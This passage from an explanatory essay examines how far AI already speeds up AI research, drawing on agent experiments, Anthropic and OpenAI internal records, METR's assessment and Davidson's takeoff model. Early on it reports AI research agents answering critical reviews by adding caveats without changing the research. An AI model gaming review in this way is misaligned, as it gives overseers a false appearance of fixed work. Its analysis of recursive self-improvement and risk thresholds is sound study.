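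Criticism didn't help the agents much either. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, and over fifteen rounds of revision the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. These results don't show that AI can already judge research better than it can do it, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive.

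Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, and found nearly all the same failures.

Anonymous peer review avoids the graders' bias but is a noisy measure of quality. In 2025, one of three papers by a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold for a conference workshop. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and mention only the ones that are accepted.

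Anthropic has some evidence that AI's judgement is improving. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, had taken a wrong turn, and asked various models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. The comparison is unfair to the researchers because Anthropic picked moments when they had chosen badly. The rise between the two models is more informative, though it depends on Claude judging Claude models' suggestions well.

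### Which parts of research AI speeds up

AI that falls short of human researchers overall can already speed up parts of their work. The evidence is strongest for optimising code and tuning a model towards a fixed score. There is also good evidence for setting up, running and debugging experiments, though Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete. For everyday programming in large, familiar projects, the trials suggest a modest, uncertain gain. There is little evidence yet that AI can be trusted to decide when an idea deserves a better test, when to abandon it, or whether the results answer the question.

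These results are enough to reject the strict human-level-threshold assumption, because people can supply the judgement that AI lacks and still benefit from its engineering. But none of these experiments measures how fast a whole laboratory makes progress. Faster coding might just mean that more experiments wait for chips or for somebody to decide which ones to run.

The results also don't show that takeoff will be slow by Christiano's definition. If the need for human judgement now limits research, an AI that acquired good judgement could remove that limit suddenly, even though earlier systems had been useful for years. The size of the jump would depend on how much of AI progress needs such judgement. Anthropic thinks most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which is close to what agents already do well. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how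 much of the work at leading companies is like that and how much is like the two questions their agents failed to answer.

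## Company records: how much AI research does AI already do?

Only a company's own records can show how much faster AI makes its research as a whole. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to publish such records, and METR spent about 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data. The results vary widely with the measure used. Anthropic's engineers merge 8 times as much code as they used to, some of its staff say they are 12 times as productive, and its models improve about twice as fast.

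### The share of code that AI writes

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Articles later claimed that this had happened at Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed the claim, even if the prediction is read charitably as applying only to Anthropic.

The figure has since come much closer to the prediction. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that engineers added to the company's shared codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have also said 90% or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is probably a little low, because the company can't trace every line that Claude wrote, and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools.

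In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Part of the extra code does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for one class of errors, and the engineer overseeing it estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but they saved Anthropic four years of work only if someone would otherwise have made them.

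### Why a lot more code can mean a little more research

Suppose a research project takes 40 hours of coding and 60 hours of choosing experiments, waiting for them to run and interpreting the results. If AI cuts the coding time to zero and everything else takes as long as before, the project takes 60 hours instead of 100. Research is then about 1.67 times as fast, and further improvements in coding can't make it any faster.

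More generally, if coding takes up a share c of the work and becomes k times as fast, the whole project becomes 1 ÷ (1 − c + c/k) times as fast.

| Coding's share of the work | Coding 3 times as fast | Coding 10 times as fast | Coding free |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.36 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 60% | 1.67 | 2.17 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 2.14 | 3.57 | 5 |

The share of code that AI writes is neither c nor k. If AI writes 80% of the lines in the 100-hour project, it saves people 32 hours of typing and debugging. But if they spend 16 hours telling it what to write and checking the result, the project still takes 84 hours, so it is only 1.19 times as fast. Human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic now that engineers merge so much more code.

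Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found the same pattern in ordinary software work, where AI raised output far more at the coding stage than in released products.

The 1.67 limit alone can't explain why Anthropic now merges 8 times as much code as before. If each project needed a fixed amount of code, 1.67 times as many projects would produce only 1.67 times as much code. Either researchers now use far more code per project because it helps, or much of the new code is worth little.

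Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues for the more optimistic reading, though some of his colleagues disagree. He calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as code from before 2025, coding agents alone have more than doubled each Anthropic researcher's effective output. He got this result under every standard economic model he tried.

A simple model shows how he could be right. Suppose extra code can partly replace other work, as when a researcher builds a tool that checks results automatically. Economists often represent this by making output proportional to code^0.4 × other work^0.6. With the same amount of other work, 8 times as much code then gives about 2.3 times as much research (8^0.4). If half of the code is worthless, it gives only about 1.7 times as much (4^0.4). The gain therefore depends heavily on the quality of the code, which is much harder to measure than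 the number of lines. Anthropic says many of its staff think Claude's code is now roughly as good as code written by people.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Coding is only part of AI research, so Anthropic now tracks the rest too. Its R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, uses a scale from Epoch AI, whose first version listed over sixty research tasks and rated how far AI automates each one. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the levels. AL0 means that AI isn't involved. At AL3, AI can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, AI works without human involvement, from identifying the problem to deploying the solution.

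In August 2026, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

News reports give different starting points for the rise. Mint reports under 1% in February, Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives 1% in March, and Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, writes "effectively nothing at the start of the year". These are compatible, since a share just under 1% in February could have reached 1% in March. Nearly all of the increase came after that.

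*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal documents and Slack messages from July 2026 and sorted them into a hierarchy whose lowest tier has 378 types of task. Claude then investigated how staff carry out each type and how much AI contributes, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level of AI contribution.

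The rise from 1% to 26% in about five months might not reflect a sudden change in what AI can do, because the index counts tasks above a threshold. If Claude was already doing large portions of most tasks under close direction, a modest improvement could move many of them across the threshold at about the same time. The 26% also doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If those tasks had taken 26% of everyone's time and now took none, research would be at most 1.35 times as fast.

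Claude judges its own work, which is an obvious weakness. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so they can monitor figures like these.

### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an automated research intern, a goal it had set the previous autumn. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines such an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

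OpenAI's agents still need a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This is consistent with the claim, because an intern works under direction, and an agent that needs one short correction can still save someone most of a day. But somebody has to notice that the agent has gone wrong, which takes time and expertise. The figure excludes tasks whose outcome OpenAI's automatic classifier couldn't determine.

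By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours failing at a task still adds a full day to the total.

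Two of OpenAI's other records are more informative. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a new high in August, but OpenAI also had far more computing power than in early 2025, so agents can't be the only cause. Fewer researchers are also asking other teams for technical help. One team stopped holding its help sessions, which suggests that agents have removed a source of delay.

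High-level planning is still a minimal share of what the agents write. OpenAI says people still set its priorities and judge which results to pursue. It expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its measures of code and experiments, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will become bottlenecks.

### Has AI doubled Anthropic's pace?

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. This is a much better test than counting code, because extra code or experiments matter only if they lead to better models.

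An amended version of the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing said only that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that in a second amendment on 10 November, Anthropic said it had determined that it met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, the company had published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, which said that the model did not meet the threshold but that this judgement was uncertain. So Anthropic is forecasting where its research is going, and hasn't claimed that any existing model has doubled the pace of that research.

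The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers interviewed staff, saw benchmark scores for models that Anthropic hadn't released, and used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which amounts to roughly two years of progress in one.

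The blogger thezvi says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that including unreleased models raised this estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Anyone who looks only at public models can more easily conclude that there was one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and no change in the underlying trend.

A faster rise in scores doesn't show that AI caused it. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. According to a summary on the website Globaia, METR's best guess is that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup by October 2026. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the overall pace has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the increase, AI alone would make progress about 1.8 times as fast, just short of the threshold. But METR wouldn't be surprised if the overall speedup were as low as 1.3 times or as high as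 3 times. With the same 80% share, AI alone would make progress between about 1.2 and 2.6 times as fast.

Chan and Huamani report two further reasons for caution in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The speedup may apply only to well-specified tasks that a program or language model can grade. Anthropic may also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent increase look too large. The first problem would matter a great deal for AI research, because benchmarks would keep improving quickly even if AI got no better at choosing what to study.

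Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning and have to rely on METR's judgement. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations anyway. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research. He also argued, reasonably, that publishing what drives the speedup would show other developers how to go faster.

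### What staff say about their own productivity

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The median answer was about 4 times as much. By autumn, staff using the company's most capable internal model were telling METR they were about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

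These answers are hard to take at face value. The developers in METR's first trial, who thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down, overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, the true figure in March would be about 2.7 instead of 4. Nobody knows whether this correction applies to different people using much better models, and Anthropic says only that the true gain was somewhat lower.

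Some of the gap between 12 and 2 would exist even if every answer were accurate. The average speedup since October 2025 covers months when staff had weaker models, and a good idea from October may not affect a benchmark until Anthropic trains its next model. Research also needs chips, so the essay *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* separates the speed of research labour from the speed of progress. If AI helped a company as much as making its employees work 5 times faster, the company's models still wouldn't necessarily improve 5 times faster.

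Staff may also be thinking mainly of the tasks they give to AI. If AI made people 12 times as fast at 45% of their work and no faster at the rest, they would be 1.7 times as fast overall.

### What the records add to the experiments

Like the experiments, the company records show that AI is better at engineering than at judging what to study. Anthropic's best model usually improved on researchers' decisions when they had taken a wrong turn. But in 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

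METR's second trial found modest, uncertain time savings, whereas Anthropic's staff report enormous ones. Both results could be roughly right, because the trial's participants and Anthropic's staff used different models for different work, and the trial probably understated the savings. METR's estimate for the whole company lies between the two and deserves more weight than either for this purpose, since it measures how quickly the models improved.

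If that estimate is even roughly correct, the assumption of a human-level threshold is false in practice as well as in principle. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, and no measured part of Anthropic's research is fully autonomous. But AI has probably helped people improve the company's models considerably faster.

The assumption also matters for safety. METR (2026) criticised the argument in Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. A company that waits for full automation before worrying about acceleration could miss the early stages. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little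 catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

None of this is an intelligence explosion yet, since progress that would have taken two years at the old pace still takes one. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but a year of faster progress with people still directing the research can't show whether the acceleration would sustain itself.

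## Davidson's takeoff model: gradual automation by one system or many

The records from Anthropic suggest that AI is already speeding up research that people still direct. Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model forecasts how long such a period will last, starting when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and ending at full automation. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes to their software and working practices within a year. Workers earn roughly half of the world's $100 trillion annual output, so AI that could automate 20% of their tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to the world economy.

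Davidson estimates how long takeoff will last by dividing a distance by a speed. The distance is how much harder it is to train AI that can do every task than AI that can do a fifth of them. The speed is how quickly training runs grow, and it rises as AI takes over more of the research.

### Effective compute

Training a model takes a certain number of arithmetic operations, which computer scientists call FLOP. Better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations, so Davidson multiplies the number of operations by the efficiency of the software and calls the product effective compute. If one operation with 2025 software is worth ten with 2020 software, a developer with the same chips has ten times as much effective compute. The summary that Open Philanthropy published breaks it into three parts:

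effective compute in the largest training run = software efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent

The continuous growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the continuous growth rates of its three parts. In an example from the *Takeoff speeds report*, spending grows at 30% a year, and chips and software each improve at 40%. Effective compute then grows at 110% a year and increases a millionfold in about 13 years.

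Davidson assumes that some amount of computing would have been enough to train AGI even with the algorithms of 2020. His median guess is 10^36 operations, adapted from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, an earlier forecast based on comparisons with brains and on trends in machine learning. The largest training run he knew of in July 2022, for Google's language model PaLM, used about 3 × 10^24. By that guess, better software, better chips and more spending together had to multiply effective compute by about 300 billion.

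### How far apart are 20% and 100%?

Davidson's best guess is that AGI takes 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks. In his central scenario, AI trained with 10^32 operations can do 20% of tasks, and AI trained with 10^36 can do all of them. But he thinks the gap could be as small as 10 times or as large as 100 million times.

The evidence for a small gap mostly measures ability on a single scale. From studies of brain volume and IQ, Davidson concludes that a brain 10% larger might add about 4.5 IQ points. Twenty-four such increases would make a brain ten times larger and add about 110 points, the difference between an IQ of 45 and one of 155. A model ten times larger also needs about ten times as much data, so training it takes about 100 times as much computing. On this reasoning, 100 times as much training computation would take AI from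 doing few human jobs to doing nearly all of them. The evidence from the board game Go is similar. DeepMind's program needed between four and nine doublings of training to improve from an intermediate amateur to the best player in the world.

Comparing tasks with one another gives a larger gap. In one extrapolation of how OpenAI's GPT models improve with scale, the hardest of several language benchmarks took about 10,000 times as much training as the easiest. Real jobs vary more than language benchmarks, so Davidson takes this as weak evidence for a gap of about 100,000 times. Slow feedback could also multiply the computing needed for training by about 100,000 if developers need a month of a model's work, rather than ten seconds, to tell whether a change helped.

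Davidson distrusts the comparisons of brains because of these differences between tasks. Someone with an IQ of 45 can't multiply seven-digit numbers in their head, but calculators have been able to multiply them for decades. AI could therefore automate a fifth of the economy's cognitive work while still being very bad at much of the rest.

Practical difficulties have the opposite effect. Suppose an AI can write a good presentation, but only from a plan in a special format. If writing the plan takes people as long as writing the presentation, the AI saves no time until it can write the plan too. If most jobs are like this, companies will automate very little until AI can do nearly everything, and the 20% mark will come shortly before the 100% mark.

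Davidson's figure of 10,000 is a compromise between these considerations. He calls the numbers in this part of his work very tentative, but the gap affects the length of takeoff more than any other factor except the amount of computing needed for AGI.

### How much does partial automation help?

If AI takes over a share x of the tasks in some kind of work, people can concentrate on the rest, so each remaining task gets 1/(1 − x) times as much human effort as before. If AI does just enough on its own tasks to keep up, total output rises by the same factor, so automating half the tasks doubles output.

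AI can soon do much more than keep up, because developers can run so many copies. How much this helps depends on whether a lot of work on one task can make up for a lack of work on another. Davidson uses a formula that is common in economics:

output = (average of y^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

Here y is the amount of work on each task, starting at 1, and ρ sets the strength of the bottleneck. His best guess is ρ = −0.5. When AI has automated half of the tasks, y is 2 for each task that people still do. If AI does an unlimited amount of work on the other half, those tasks add nothing to the average, because a huge number to a negative power is almost zero. Output is then (0.5 × 2^−0.5)^−2, which is 8. In general, when AI has automated a fraction x of the tasks, the upper limit on output at this value of ρ is 1/(1 − x)^3.

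| Share of tasks automated | Output if AI only keeps up: 1/(1 − x) | Output with unlimited AI work: 1/(1 − x)^3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.95 |
| 50% | 2 | 8 |
| 75% | 4 | 64 |

Output approaches the upper limit slowly as AI work increases. With half of the tasks automated, output is 4.6 when each automated task gets ten times as much work as each human one, and 6.6 when it gets a hundred times as much. The limit also depends heavily on ρ, for which Davidson had only weakly relevant evidence. At ρ = −1, the exponent falls from 3 to 2, and unlimited AI work on half of the tasks raises output only fourfold.

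Davidson applies the same reasoning to the economy, chip research and software research. In the full model, he adds tasks that neither people nor AI can do by thinking because they need machines. His "wild guess" is that unlimited AGI without extra equipment would raise world output about sixfold and speed up chip research about a hundredfold. For software research, the equipment is the computing power that researchers use for experiments.

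These multipliers describe the immediate effect of automation. If research becomes four times as productive, researchers use up the easy discoveries sooner, so progress doesn't stay four times as fast. The simulation accounts for this by making each further improvement harder to find.

### The loop

Epoch AI programmed the model and put a version online that anyone can adjust. At each time step, the program repeats the same four operations:

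1. It multiplies software efficiency, operations per dollar and spending to find the effective compute in the largest training run.
2. It converts effective compute into the share of tasks that AI can do, and checks that there are enough chips to run AI in place of all the people who do them.
3. It calculates how much this automation adds to software research, chip research and world output.
4. It updates software, chips and spending, which determine effective compute at the next step.

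Human investment also grows, and it grows faster once AI's economic potential is obvious. Davidson calls this moment "wake up", and his best guess is that it comes when AI could readily automate 6% of tasks. The effects of human and AI effort multiply, so if people double their investment in chip research and AI doubles what the investment achieves, research input rises fourfold.

The three parts of effective compute respond at different speeds. The 2.2-year doubling time in the opening discussion of growth is based on Davidson's estimate for software. For chips, he estimates that each doubling of cumulative research spending doubles operations per dollar about five times. But cumulative spending is already so large that raising the yearly growth of research budgets from 5% to 17% takes more than a decade to have its full effect.

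Davidson guessed that total spending on chips would double every three years, based partly on how fast factories expanded munitions production in wartime. Spending on the largest training run can rise much faster, because a developer can use a larger share of the chips that already exist. Davidson expected that share to triple each year after wake-up, until the largest run used around a tenth of the world's computing power.

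### The forecasts of 2023

In Davidson's simplest calculation, crossing the gap takes about 8 years without any help from AI. One of the four tenfold increases comes from using a larger share of the world's chips, and the other three take about 2.5 years each. In the full model, which includes more delays, such as the time it takes to build chip factories, the crossing takes about 12 years without automation. That falls to about 5 years when AI helps with research and production, so automation makes the crossing roughly 2.5 times as fast.

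A toy model shows where the 2.5 comes from. Let x now be the share of tasks that AI can't yet do, and suppose that AI crosses the gap at a speed of 1/x. The speed is 1.25 when 80% of tasks remain, 2 when half remain and 10 when a tenth remain. At a constant speed of 1, going from x = 0.8 to x = 0 would take 0.8 units of time. With automation, it takes

0.8² ÷ 2 = 0.32

and 0.8 ÷ 0.32 is 2.5. Three-quarters of that time goes on the first half of the distance, so progress speeds up most near the end. The benefit would be larger if the speed followed the upper limit in the table. Crossing at a speed of 1/x³ would take 0.8⁴ ÷ 4, or about 0.1, which is nearly eight times as fast as with no automation.

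Davidson was unsure of almost every input, so he also ran 10,000 simulations with different values. He then used his judgement to adjust the results for things the model leaves out. The table gives the length of takeoff in years, assuming full automation happens by 2100.

| Percentile | Simulation: whole economy | Simulation: software and chip research | Davidson's own view: whole economy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
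| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 4.3 | 3 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 14.6 | 20 |

The simulated median is shorter than the 5 years in the central scenario for two reasons. First, Davidson excluded combinations of inputs that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, which lowered the median gap from 10,000 to about 2,000. Second, the simulations allow for research being easier to automate than other work, in which case AI is already speeding up its own development considerably by the time it can do 20% of tasks in the economy.

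Some simulated takeoffs last less than a year even though AI improves without any sudden jump. This happens when the gap is small and developers have been using only a tiny share of the world's chips. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives the example of one company buying most of a year's output from the chipmaker TSMC or the chip designer Nvidia and making its next training run 100 times larger. If the gap were only a factor of 100, that one run would cross it. Davidson gave more weight to very short takeoffs than the simulations do, mainly because he assigned a probability of about 6% to a discontinuity, meaning a jump of at least ten years' progress at the earlier rate. He also expected practical delays to make most takeoffs about 30% longer.

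Davidson expected the step from AGI to superintelligence to take less than a year. Suppose 20,000 researchers double the efficiency of AI software in two years, which is 40,000 years of work. If doubling it again takes 100 times as much work by the time AGI arrives, that will be 4 million years of work. A developer that needed 10^32 operations to train AGI might be able to run 100 million copies on a tenth of the same chips, and they would finish in about 15 days. This estimate ignores the time experiments take, which he recognised could be a bottleneck. If AGI turned out to need very little computation to train, developers might also lack the chips to run enough copies to speed up research much.

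### One system or many

Davidson's definition allows AGI to be many systems, so the calculation depends only on which tasks some AI can do and whether there are enough chips to run it. A program that writes code and another that designs experiments could automate two research tasks without either being able to do the other's job. Davidson still expects a single system that beats people at nearly everything to follow soon after.

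The simulated takeoff therefore doesn't depend on the single-system assumption, but it also doesn't show whether Hanson was right to expect many rival projects. The model has one level of software efficiency for the whole world, as though every developer could use every discovery at once, and it ties AI's abilities to the largest training run, regardless of who owns it. One company with a secret lead would look the same in the model as ten companies that copy one another. If rivals waste effort on the same discoveries, a user can represent this only by making extra researchers less productive.

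### Early automation

The model also drops the assumption that takeoff begins only after AI reaches human level, since AI starts making small contributions to research long before it can do all of it. The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that AI's effect on software and chips becomes significant, compared with the growth in human investment, once AI has automated about 25% of cognitive tasks. For spending on training, the threshold is about 45%. Allowing for bottlenecks would make both thresholds somewhat higher.

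Davidson's model still has a smaller threshold within each task, because AI adds nothing to a task until it can do it readily, and then it can take over completely. Davidson handles this by dividing work into the smallest possible subtasks, so that AI either does a subtask or doesn't. This is a reasonable simplification for a job like proofreading, but it fits research agents less well. OpenAI's agents, for example, can save researchers time even on tasks where people have to step in. Because the model counts only full automation, it probably underestimates AI's early contribution.

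### One number still sets the order

Davidson partly keeps the assumption that intelligence is a single quantity. In his model, AI becomes good at different tasks at different times, and it can be far better than people at some tasks while still unable to do others. That is why his gap is so wide. But every task has its own position on the scale of effective compute, and AI becomes able to do the tasks in a fixed order. An AI trained with 10^34 operations can do everything that one trained with 10^32 can, and more.

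Real developers can change the order. If two companies have equal effective compute, but one concentrates on coding and the other on writing, each may be able to do things that the other can't. In Davidson's model, they would be equally capable. The order could also depend on data, which he leaves out. If a company hires thousands of biologists to write training examples, its models might learn to plan experiments earlier than their effective compute would predict. Davidson suggests that a fuller model might have a gap that developers could cross with either more compute or better data.

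He also built a one-dimensional version, in which AI surpasses people at all tasks at roughly the same time. According to Open Philanthropy, it implies a takeoff of about 0.5 to 2 years, compared with the main simulation's median of about 3 years. Treating intelligence as a single quantity therefore seems to shorten takeoff by a third to five-sixths. Some of that difference may come from other features of the two models, but it makes sense that takeoff would be shorter. If all abilities rise together, little time passes between AI that is useful for a fifth of the work and AI that can do the rest.

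By this reasoning, the objection to a single scale, that AI's abilities will arrive unevenly, is a good reason to expect a slower takeoff but not a later AGI. Suppose AGI needs 10^36 operations. Widening the gap from a factor of 10,000 to a factor of a million lowers the point at which AI can do 20% of tasks from 10^32 operations to 10^30. AI then starts speeding up research and attracting investment sooner, so AGI arrives sooner too. When Davidson adjusted the model to make takeoff two years shorter, full automation came three years later, so takeoff must have started five years later.

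### Criticisms and replies

Critics object that this relationship between takeoff and AGI's arrival holds only if whatever slows takeoff doesn't change the other inputs. If takeoff is slow because companies struggle to fit AI into their work, the same struggle could make it harder for plentiful AI work to replace scarce human work and discourage companies from paying for AI that thinks for a long time. When we widen the gap from 10,000 to 10 million, strengthen the bottleneck and remove the option of extra thinking time, the same model gives a slower takeoff and a later AGI. So Davidson's finding usefully corrects the idea that a slow takeoff must mean a distant AGI, but it doesn't always hold.

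A more technical problem is that the program calculates the difficulty of the tasks AI learns first from the two numbers Davidson chose for AGI and for the gap. The table shows the effective compute needed for each level of automation in his central scenario, and in a second scenario where the hardest tasks are 1,000 times harder but the 20% mark stays the same.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AGI at 10^36 | AGI at 10^39 |
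| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 4 × 10^30 | 3 × 10^29 |
| 10% | 1 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^30 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 50% | 5 × 10^33 | 10^35 |
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^39 |

Making the hardest tasks harder in the model has also made the easiest ones about 12 times easier, so AI reaches 6% automation and sets off the surge of investment about 2.5 years sooner. The greater difficulty of the hardest tasks doesn't justify this earlier date. If we learned that running a whole research project takes far more training than we had thought, we wouldn't conclude that AI could draft emails sooner.

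Davidson defends this by arguing that if tasks above the 20% mark are close together in difficulty, tasks below it probably are too. That is plausible as a rough starting assumption, but a user may have evidence about hard tasks that doesn't apply to easy ones. When a critic changed the program so that the difficulty of the easy tasks stayed fixed, takeoff with the harder version of AGI took 11 years instead of about 8.6. The fault can therefore shift the results by years, though it doesn't overturn the general picture.

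Another difficulty is that Davidson's list of tasks comes from the economy of 2020, but automation may create new jobs that AI can't do at first. He suggests strengthening the bottleneck and including any new tasks in the requirements for AGI. Critics reply that the amount of computing needed for AGI would then depend on which tasks exist when it arrives, so users would have to predict much of the future before they could use the model to forecast it. The problem matters less if takeoff is short, because new occupations would have little time to develop.

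Another objection is that the model makes it too easy to speed up research by adding workers. Under the online version's best-guess settings, a much harsher penalty for parallel work, so severe that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about 7%, delays full automation by about five years, from 2040 to 2045. Defenders of the model also argue that an AI assistant that doubles every researcher's speed differs from a second researcher, who might duplicate the first one's work. The objection is stronger after full automation, when progress would depend on coordinating millions of AI copies.

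Davidson raises a historical objection to his own model. AI took decades to go from amateur to champion level at chess, checkers and Go, so it might also take more than ten years to cross the human range for most paid work. He replies that investment in game-playing programs grew slowly and that the programs didn't help to design their successors. He adds that the range that matters for the economy is narrower, because employers don't pay complete beginners. These replies are reasonable, but he still calls the question a very important one for further work.

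Davidson's forecasts of a three-year takeoff also leave out the time it takes to put AI to use. If people remain in control of AI, he expected about ten years between AI actually doing 20% of economic tasks and doing more than 95%, although it might go from being able to do 20% to being able to do more than 95% in about three. Regulation and customers' distrust should delay the use of AI in AI research less, since companies do that work internally. The forecasts are therefore better guides to what AI companies could do than to how quickly the rest of the economy would change.

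Some critics doubted that any amount of extra computing would enable language models to reason abstractly. This criticism looks weaker now that leading models can, as of late 2026, solve research-level mathematics and most of an unfamiliar set of puzzle environments. That doesn't prove that the algorithms of 2020 would have been enough, because developers also found new training methods, including those behind reasoning models. Davidson's framework counts any such discovery as more effective compute, which makes the original assumption about 2020 algorithms very hard to test.

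### What events have overtaken

Several of the model's starting values are now out of date. Davidson assumed AI investment would start at tens of billions of dollars a year, and companies now invest far more. If the surge he expected after wake-up has already begun, it may have come before AI could readily automate 20% of tasks. This could slow takeoff. One way to get a takeoff of under a year was for a developer to multiply its share of the world's chips very quickly, which is impossible if the largest training runs already use a substantial share when takeoff starts.

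His rule against simulations in which AI can already do more than 5% of AI research would also need to change. By August 2026, Claude led 26% of the research tasks at Anthropic. The rule was meant to match the world of 2022 and would now exclude many realistic simulations, although leading a task under supervision isn't quite the same as readily automating it.

The Anthropic figure also allows a rough check on the automation formula. With x = 26%, research output should rise by a factor of between 1.35 and about 2.5. METR's best guess implies a factor of about 1.8, which is inside that range. This supports the formula only weakly, because the range is wide and METR's estimate is uncertain.

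Davidson was also right to let extra thinking time replace some training. He cited an experiment in which generating 100 solutions to each maths problem and picking the best improved a model's performance as much as making it 30 times larger. Reasoning models have since made thinking longer a normal way to get better answers. When Davidson included this trade-off in his takeoff model, AGI arrived about five years earlier in the central scenario.

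In the main simulations, 1% of runs reached full automation by about September 2025. Full automation didn't happen by then, but that tells us very little about the median date of 2043. The size of the gap is also still unknown, because nobody has built AGI and found out how much more training it takes than today's systems. If AGI turned out to need about 10^31 operations of training instead of 10^36, the simulated median takeoff would fall from 2.9 years to 1.7.

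## Growth models of automated AI research: the conditions for an explosion

Davidson's 2023 simulation has so many parts that it is hard to tell which make progress accelerate. Economists have since built models simple enough to solve on paper. In most of these models, they hold the stock of chips fixed to see whether AI that does AI research would speed up progress by itself. Several of the models now have parameters estimated from records of real AI progress.

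Modellers often define an explosion by the shape of a growth curve. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reserve "intelligence explosion" for AI capabilities that reach infinity in a finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. Neither term means that years of progress take months. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, a decade of progress would take a year without self-sustaining acceleration. Self-sustaining acceleration could also be too slow for most people to call it an explosion.

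### Returns to research after full automation

Most of the models contain some version of this equation:

growth rate of S = c × R^λ ÷ S^β

S is software efficiency, R is the current amount of research effort, and c is a constant. λ measures how much extra effort speeds up research, so it is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better. The returns to research effort, r, equal λ ÷ β.

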